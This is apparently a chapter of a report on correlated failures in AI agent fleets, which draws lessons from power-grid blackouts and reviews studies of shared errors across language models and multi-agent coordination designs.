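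Suppose the control system lets the level in a tank rise too far once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If these failures are unrelated, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a tenth of the control failures also disable the safety system, the tank overflows about once in 92 years. As in the beta-factor model, the shared failures account for most of the remaining risk.

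Separation costs money, and a faulty safety sensor can shut down a healthy plant. Separation also depends on having a safe state, which for the tank is a closed valve. A grid has no such simple option, because disconnecting a generator protects the generator but leaves the rest of the grid without its power.

### A control room without alarms

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on a central computer system to sound an alarm when equipment failed. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled, leaving new data unprocessed. The system didn't alert the operators to this failure, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the equipment was working normally.

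At 14:41 the main server failed, and its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup computer as designed. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff had not told the operators about the failures or checked with them that the alarms were working again.

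Three high-voltage lines then failed within 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was overloaded, as they were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The loss of another line, Sammis-Star, then triggered the wider cascade, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003).

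Most of the central system still worked. It collected accurate data and let operators control equipment. FirstEnergy also lost its automatic generation control twice that afternoon, for about 27 minutes in all, but the Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. The grid could apparently manage for a while without part of its central control, and the greater danger was that operators didn't know they had lost their alarms.

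Neighboring organizations had better information but couldn't make good use of it. AEP, another utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report. AEP later asked its own regional coordinator to arrange to reduce the load on the same line, but the line failed for good while they were discussing the options. FirstEnergy's coordinator received a signal when the first of the three lines failed, but its software showed only a change in some circuit breakers, and its staff didn't discover the failure until that evening. Overlapping authorities did provide a second view of the grid, as their supporters would expect, but they were too slow to act on it.

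According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, but its operators didn't know they needed to.

### Separate devices with the same settings

Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Each inverter measures the grid and stays connected or disconnects based on its own readings. Inverters that don't communicate resemble a fleet of independent agents, and a shared setting can make them fail together.

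Germany discovered such a setting before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required inverters on local low-voltage networks to disconnect as soon as the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when solar power was rare. By about 2011, the rule could have turned a small surplus of power into a large shortage on a sunny day, by removing far more than the 3,000 megawatts (MW) that continental Europe keeps in reserve for sudden losses. In 2012 the German government ordered grid operators to retrofit hundreds of thousands of older installations. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% per hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 10,000 MW of solar power would therefore fall by 400 MW instead of shutting off completely.

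A similar weakness did cause losses in California. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a fault on a 500-kilovolt line. Relays correctly cleared it in about 42 milliseconds, and the fault itself didn't disconnect any solar plants. But nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid.

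About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that misread the frequency. Manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters and found that one inverter model measured the distorted wave as below 57 hertz, though the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. The inverters disconnected within 10 milliseconds, too soon to check the reading again. NERC traced this setting to one of its own standards, which listed "instantaneous trip" next to 57 hertz. The standard allowed generators to disconnect at that point, but many manufacturers believed it required them to.

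Another 450 MW or so was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had fallen by more than 10%, as most were set to do at the time. Investigators collected data from 26 solar developments and ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). Buying from several suppliers evidently doesn't help much if they all use the same setting. Similarly, Ron and colleagues traced shared errors in AI-written programs to an ambiguous specification.

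The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The pauses at low voltage were harder to eliminate. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. Faults continued to cause large losses of solar power elsewhere. In May 2021, Texas lost more than 1,100 MW, some of it up to 200 miles from the fault (NERC, 2021). NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) covers another widespread loss, in Utah.

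### Three strikes in Virginia

Demand can disappear suddenly too. On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a 230-kilovolt line in an area of Virginia with many data centers. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the area had six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centers with a total demand of about 1,500 MW switched to backup power, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

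Most of the data centers disconnected from the grid together. Many had a rule to disconnect after a set number of voltage dips, typically three in one minute. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, sums up the rule as "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment. The rule also required someone to reconnect each data center by hand, so the demand didn't return for hours.

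Each rule makes sense on its own. Many faults on power lines are temporary, so trying to reconnect a line is worthwhile, and a data center that sees repeated dips has good reason to expect more. The trouble came from combining the rules, so neither the owner of the line nor any single data center could have found it by testing its own equipment.

The grid coped this time. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down by switching off some equipment. But they had planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of this much demand. In January, NERC (2026) published a review of similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines.

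### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the findings in detail. The panel found that the blackout had several causes, and that both central decisions and local devices contributed.

The blackout began with a voltage problem. Voltage depends on the balance of reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while heavily loaded lines and most customers' machines absorb it.

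| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid oscillates |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation affects much of Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
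| 12:33:19 | Load shedding starts, and Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

Operators stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage and made excessive voltage more likely. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators, notes that the measures followed an agreed French and Spanish procedure and that voltages were still within the permitted range afterwards.

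Local devices then turned high voltage into a collapse. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When one disconnected, it stopped absorbing, so the voltage rose and the next plant disconnected. Some plants disconnected too early because their protection settings were below the required limits. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and grid operators couldn't see or control most of them.

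The safety margin was also thin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but operators had to switch it on by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of its capacity was in use, and operators had little more than a minute to connect the rest.

Load shedding apparently made the Iberian blackout worse. Relays disconnected customers because the frequency was falling, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). The relays worked as designed, but their designers had prepared for falling frequency, and Europe had never had a blackout caused by high voltage.

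The organizations involved disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, blamed power plants that had not provided the voltage control required by regulation. The panel also found that several large conventional plants fell short of this requirement, and that the rules set no financial penalty for this failure. But according to Bialek, Spain's regulator opened an investigation into both Red Eléctrica and the power companies in April 2026.

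The panel's main remedies would expand both automatic local control and central oversight. Power plants would respond to the voltage they measure, and equipment that operators had switched by hand would work automatically. Grid operators would verify power plants' protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on ordinary days. A fleet of agents might similarly need quick local limits and an office that checks whether those limits are all set the same way.

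### How much connection is best

Connections between power grids can spread a failure or help grids recover from one. Portugal required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problem of its own, according to Bialek, but its link to Spain brought its grid down. Links also helped both countries recover. Several Spanish regions failed to restart on their own and had to draw power from their neighbors.

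*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this trade-off with a simple model. Points in a network hold grains of sand, which represent load, and new grains fall on random points. When a point has as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link. Its neighbors may topple in turn, so a single grain can set off a cascade. A few grains disappear along the way, which keeps the network from filling up.

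The main simulations used two networks of 2,000 points each. Every point had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075 (about one point in 13 linked to the other network), the chance that more than half of a network would topple fell by about 70%. At higher values of p, that chance rose again.

The initial improvement follows from the average number of further topplings that each toppling causes. In an isolated network, that average is one, so a cascade can continue for a long time. With links between the networks, each toppling causes an average of 1 − p/4 further topplings in its own network and p/4 in the other. At p = 0.075, these figures are 0.981 and 0.019. The small reduction compounds, so after 50 steps the average number of topplings in the original network would be 0.39 instead of 1 if no load came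 back.

With too many links, load comes back, and cascades from the other network spread in more easily. Each new link also increases the load the two networks can hold, which feeds larger cascades. The largest cascades across both networks therefore grew as p increased, even while each network became safer on its own. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones instead of adding new links, these system-wide cascades did not grow significantly, so the extra load mattered more than the connection itself.

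The best number of links may also differ between two connected networks. When one had three internal links per point and the other had four, the first did best with p at about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. Tests on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, joined by eight lines, gave broadly similar results. But the model is based on sand, which doesn't follow the laws of electricity, so a grid operator can't use it to decide how many lines to build. ENTSO-E's chair told Reuters that doubling Spain's links to other countries would not have prevented the Iberian blackout, The Sun reported.

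*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali and Veneman, 2014) compared several models of the links between a power grid and its control network. In most of the models that included the physics of power flow, more links made the grid less vulnerable. The exception was an extreme case in which a communication failure immediately caused a power failure. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that local control stations make linked networks more robust. A central controller is therefore safer if the parts below it can continue without it. In a refund fleet, for example, agents might keep paying small, routine claims and hold the rest while the orchestrator is down.

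### What carries over to agents

Several of these failures could easily happen in a fleet. If the retailer's fraud monitor freezes, the lack of alerts looks like a day without fraud. The retailer could detect a freeze by sending a fraudulent test claim through the system every few minutes and checking that the monitor reports it. A backup orchestrator that loads the first one's full history may get stuck at the same point, as FirstEnergy's second server did.

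Identical thresholds are also a risk. Suppose each agent stops after three failed payments, and the payment company's software makes three attempts before it reports an outage. A short interruption could then stop all 1,000 agents at once. Different thresholds or random delays would spread out the stops, much as Germany's gradual rule does for solar power. The retailer would find this problem only by testing its agents together with the payment software.

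The separation of safety from control also applies to agent fleets. A limit on refunds is more reliable in the payment tool than in an agent's prompt, because the tool can enforce it even when the agent misunderstands a refund claim. The same reasoning supports having a way to stop agents without going through the orchestrator.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Local control of a grid is so effective because every generator can measure the frequency and correct its own output. No agent can measure how many wrong refunds the fleet is paying, and the retailer may not find out until it reviews its accounts weeks later.

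Grid engineers also know the physics of their system. After the Blue Cut fire, NERC and its partners simulated a worse fault and estimated that voltage could fall low enough to make 7,200 MW of solar plants pause. They concluded from this that the plants should be back at full output within five seconds. Nobody has comparable equations for how 1,000 agents will respond to a new kind of forged receipt. Engineers can also measure how often a valve sticks and test exactly when a relay disconnects. An agent may follow an instruction 1,000 times and then misread it in an unusual case, and its failure rate may change when the supplier updates the model.

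Errors also spread differently from electrical load. When a line fails, the limited amount of power it carried moves to other lines. Any number of agents can copy a bad tip without weakening it, so the best value of p in the sand model does not apply to a fleet's messages. The model is more relevant to overload, for example when one group of agents stops and its claims pass to another.

In one respect, a refund fleet is easier to protect than a grid, because customers can wait an hour for a refund while a hospital needs uninterrupted electricity. The retailer can therefore use a safety system that stops payments at the first sign of trouble, even if it is often wrong. Agents that manage a factory or a hospital's equipment could not always be stopped so readily.

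## How often AI models make the same mistakes

When researchers give many AI models the same questions, the models share far more mistakes than chance would produce, whether they are copies of one model or come from rival companies. A retailer that asks three agents to check the same refund may therefore not get three separate judgments. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models being alike and how much from some questions being hard for any model.

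### Copies of one model

Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), and in a fleet they often have the same instructions. Their runs still differ because the software normally picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model computes. Even with this randomness turned off, runs can differ because tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once, according to research cited in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they counted.

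Copies that take different paths can still arrive at the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

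Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the error specific to a single answer. Averaging many answers cancels only u. In the typical model, c accounted for about 91% of the variance, so teams of 30 copies had an error only 1.7% smaller than one copy's. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging them would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

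A standard formula converts such a correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent answers, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.906, answers from 30 copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, and 30 answers with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. The copies did not influence one another, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that their errors were unrelated within any single question. The correlation arises because a model is much more likely to get some questions wrong than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty formula.

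More capable models make fewer mistakes, but copies of the same model share more of the mistakes that remain. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for reading hints, and the models had to infer which one from the opening moves. The table covers players the models had some evidence about.

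| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies all wrong | All wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

A single copy's error rate falls by almost two-thirds from the first row to the last, but the chance that all three copies are wrong falls by less than half. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three other copies also misread that player 78% of the time. At its highest thinking setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens and was no more accurate about these players.

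Some of the shared mistakes came from the prompt. When a player had received no hint, most copies chose the convention listed first in the prompt. Beaumaster and Schrater broke this pattern by swapping the labels for half of the copies, but the resulting teams still did worse than teams with independent errors.

People share mistakes too. When people labeled the same images, three of them were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Among forecasters, the figure was 2.7. Forecasters who saw each other's predictions shared more errors than those on different teams, but forecasters who had only their training in common did not.

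### Models from different developers

Switching to other developers' models should help if each developer's training leaves different gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. The study measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Counting only those questions keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

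When both models in a pair answered a HELM question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. By the study's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

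Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to more firms helped them much less than it would have if the firms had judged independently.

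These models are now old, but newer ones also fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56. In a group of six leading models, two from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as two of Google's Gemini models (0.40). A leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to how independent the models are, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues.

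### Three models forecast the same events

AI models can make similar errors even in forecasting, which lacks the ready-made wrong answers that can lead many models to the same mistake on multiple-choice tests. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 with theirs. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise added.

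The models may have read about some of the outcomes in training, since the events dated from as early as 2019. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check can miss cases where only one or two of the models had read about the outcome, or where the models had read about it but were less confident.

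A more serious problem is that both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If half of the questions end in yes, two people who choose every forecast at random between 0% and 100% will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. High correlations on this measure are therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike. Better evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of yes, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

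### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

On tests with right and wrong answers, models that find the same questions hard will fail together even if nothing else connects them. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated. If each instead gets every easy question right and has an independent, even chance on the hardest fifth, the figure rises to 90%.

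Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the HELM and Hugging Face data. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study. They used a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Agreement counts as excessive only if it goes beyond what this formula predicts. When Jo and colleagues let easiness vary between questions, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

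However, they also prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They fitted the formula to each answer option separately, so a wrong answer that every model tends to choose counts as a property of the question, even if the models choose it because they learned from the same text. The result also depends on which models are included. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess almost disappeared, because "hard" then meant hard for OpenAI's models. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. Shared mistakes are therefore hardest to detect when all the available models make them.

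Jo and colleagues conclude that question difficulty does not fully explain why the models on Hugging Face make the same mistakes. Those models formed two groups that matched their origins, such as common contributors and model families, and did not match skill in particular subjects. They could not determine whether the same is true of HELM, whose models may be too similar to one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had also answered. All nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy that the panel lost because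 its models failed together. This measure may miss some of the difficulty, though, because a question that people find easy may still be hard for any language model.

Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models' mistakes on one of their two tests. But they measured difficulty using small open models, which made mostly different mistakes, so the adjustment could hardly have removed much of the correlation. Beaumaster and Schrater's result is more convincing because they estimated difficulty from the same models they tested. Difficulty explained most of the joint failures, but three copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected from difficulty alone. The two weakest models showed no such excess.

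Researchers have the same dispute about open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models gave strikingly similar answers to requests with many possible answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which differ more anyway. With a stricter comparison, a smaller effect remained.

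When a forged receipt gets past three checkers, the retailer loses the same amount whether the forgery was hard to spot or the checkers were too alike, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If the receipt would fool any model, buying one from another company won't help, and the retailer would do better to ask the courier for tracking records.

### How far training can reduce joint mistakes

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how rarely several models trained on the same data can all be wrong about the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. The theory covers models that sort cases into two classes, such as valid and invalid claims.

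If the data lack the necessary information, training more models on them won't supply it. Suppose one valid claim in 1,000 has a handwritten receipt, and the models learn from 1,000 claims. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no handwritten receipt, in which case every model may reject claims that have one. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 claims, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the highest acceptable chance that all the models fail.

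If the failures instead depend on random choices during training, such as the model's starting values, repeated training on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues assume a stable training method. With the same random choices but two different samples of data, it gives the same answer about a case with a probability of at least 1 − s. Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, and suppose it is below one-half. Then, for a share of at least 1 − √s of possible samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

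(2q + √s)ᵏ.

If q is 5% and s is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three models will all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. Stability leads to more varied mistakes because a bad sample rarely does a stable method much harm. Most of the method's mistakes therefore come from unlucky random choices, and new random choices can avoid them.

Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to split the data and train each model on a separate part, because stable methods need a lot of data. The models' mistakes about a given case are then independent, but each model has less data to learn from and may be less accurate.

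A retailer that rents one finished model and runs 1,000 copies can't use either method, because it doesn't control the training. Drawing several answers from the model helps only with claims it sometimes gets right. The theory also doesn't cover models that share pretrained components, as many commercial systems do.

### When suppliers fail together

Models that never make the same mistake can still stop working at the same time. On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic's problem affected several Claude models, its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and the connection other companies' software uses to reach Claude. An agent can't take its next step until its model answers, so fleets at many unrelated organizations could stall at once, regardless of how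 each one directed its agents.

Anthropic's, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's AI services all have outages fairly often, but in *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) reported that they had failed at the same time, which is unusual. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific Time. At OpenAI, a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from about 7:43 to 8:17. Some of SpaceXAI's Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and the company confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis.

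Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI also apologized to its "compute partners", the companies that use its data centers. One of its customers is Anthropic, which rents the Colossus 1 data center for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Nobody has confirmed that the Memphis outage caused Claude's problems, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or had a hidden common cause. But a retailer that kept Grok as a backup for Claude could have lost both that morning. To find such links in advance, it would have to ask its suppliers where their models run.

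### Why these figures are not β or ρ

Most of these measurements are not estimates of β, the share of failures with a common cause, or ρ, the correlation between agents, as used in the formulas for shared failures. The 60% from HELM measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If a refund checker can only approve or reject, two wrong checkers always agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. The 0.906 from the estimation questions was measured on answers to the same question, whereas the agents in the refund fleet each handle a different claim.

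Even a correlation in whether decisions are right or wrong, such as Hossain and colleagues' 0.56, describes only pairs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses such a correlation, ρ, as if it were β. It says a group's chance of failure is at most ρp + (1 − ρ)P, where p is one agent's chance of failure and P is the group's chance if the agents failed independently.

Two earlier examples show how far off this can be. In the first, 10% of bad refunds are clever forgeries, and each of three checkers misses half of them. In the second, three equally common kinds of forgery together make up 7.5% of bad refunds, and each checker recognizes a different kind. In both, each checker misses 5% of bad refunds, and the correlation between any two checkers is 0.47.

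| Bad refunds that get past | Limit from the formula | Each checker misses half of the forgeries | Each checker recognizes one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checkers | 2.4% | 1.25% | 0% |
| A majority vote | 2.75% | 5% | 7.5% |

A majority vote exceeds the supposed limit in both examples. The paper also states that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could have a correlation of about 0.99 and still reach "Six Sigma" reliability, which usually means 3.4 failures per million. But the paper's formula gives a limit of almost 5% for these agents.

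Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. The retailer could do this by giving all its checkers the same past claims and counting how often two, three or more of them miss the same bad refund.

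## Whether a central check stops errors or spreads them

A controller can reverse a wrong refund before any money leaves the company, but it can also give all 1,000 agents the same wrong rule. In experiments with small teams, review by a controller or by other agents catches mistakes, but the overhead of coordination often cancels the gain. These experiments provide much less evidence about a controller's own mistakes, because a bad instruction usually spoils one test task rather than a whole round of decisions.

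### The scaling study

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the four designs, and also tested a single agent. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of design, model and test. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six tests covered financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line jobs and planning in the game Minecraft. Every design had the same tools and task prompts, and a matched budget averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

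| Design | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Distributed | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The study measures overhead in extra turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. The last column divides each design's failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but the table uses the lower figures calculated from their average success rates.

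Centralized and distributed teams solved almost the same share of tasks, and neither did clearly better than one agent alone. Only the independent agents did much worse, because their design had no way to reject a wrong answer.

### What the 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a controller. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from traces, or records of every step the agents took. They can't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent already fails 53.4% of the time.

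Even on those terms, the figure is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type and found no coordination failures among the independent agents, which exchange no messages. Yet that design has by far the highest score for work caused by coordination failures.

The score is also a poor predictor of whether a team will succeed. The distributed teams had a higher score than the centralized teams (7.8 versus 4.4) but solved slightly more tasks. In a statistical model that took other factors into account, amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.66). On tasks that a single agent already did well, higher amplification went with lower success (p = 0.02), but this result is not significant after correcting for testing 19 factors at once. Kim and colleagues also used a single amplification value for each of the five designs across all six tests, so the model can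 hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the designs.

The rates of specific errors are better evidence that checking works. Single agents left out necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for distributed teams and 8.3% for centralized teams. The rates of self-contradiction for those three designs were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. On average, designs with checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. A controller was somewhat better than peers at catching these mistakes, but peers also caught many.

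### Gains in finance, losses in planning

A junior analyst might answer each of the financial questions in 15 to 30 minutes. A single agent went through news and company filings in sequence and didn't examine any of them in depth. In a centralized team, one agent studied regulation and news, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effects on the business. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The single agent's success rate was 34.9% and the team's was 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

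Most of this gain probably came from dividing the work rather than from the orchestrator's check. Independent agents, whose answers nobody checked, improved on the single agent by 57%, or about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the centralized team. Distributed teams reached 60.9% and hybrids 60.4%.

In the Minecraft test, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent completed 56.8% of the tasks, hybrid teams 34.6%, distributed teams 33.2%, centralized teams 28.2% and independent agents 17.0%. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. The first two jobs were pointless because the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, yet the team spent part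 of its fixed budget on messages about them.

The differences on the other tests were smaller. Distributed teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at web research, while centralized teams did 0.2% better. Centralized teams did 19.2% worse on command-line jobs. No kind of team beat a single agent at software repair.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. In a stricter analysis that accounts for having only six tests, the term for diminishing returns from more agents is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Still, the threshold predicted the outcome in 94% of 16 cases on the two tests added later.

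Finance is the better comparison for the refund fleet because agents can settle 1,000 claims separately, without waiting for one another. But the retailer's agents are right 98% of the time, far above the 45% threshold, so a check has few mistakes to catch and could easily cost more than it saves.

### Hybrids, mixed teams and larger teams

In the scaling study, combining the two designs in a hybrid mostly added messages. Hybrids took 44.3 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for centralized teams and 7.2 for a single agent, and solved no more tasks. Misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination failures occurred in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a controller alone. Rounding and conversion errors were also more common, at 26.4% compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for a single agent, because agents passed them on.

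The budgets may not have been fully equal. Success per 1,000 tokens fell from 67.7 for the single agent to 13.6 for the hybrid, a proportionally larger drop than in success itself. If both designs had used the same total number of tokens, the two measures would have fallen by the same proportion. The messages between agents presumably used tokens on top of the matched reasoning budget, which would make the teams' results look better than they were.

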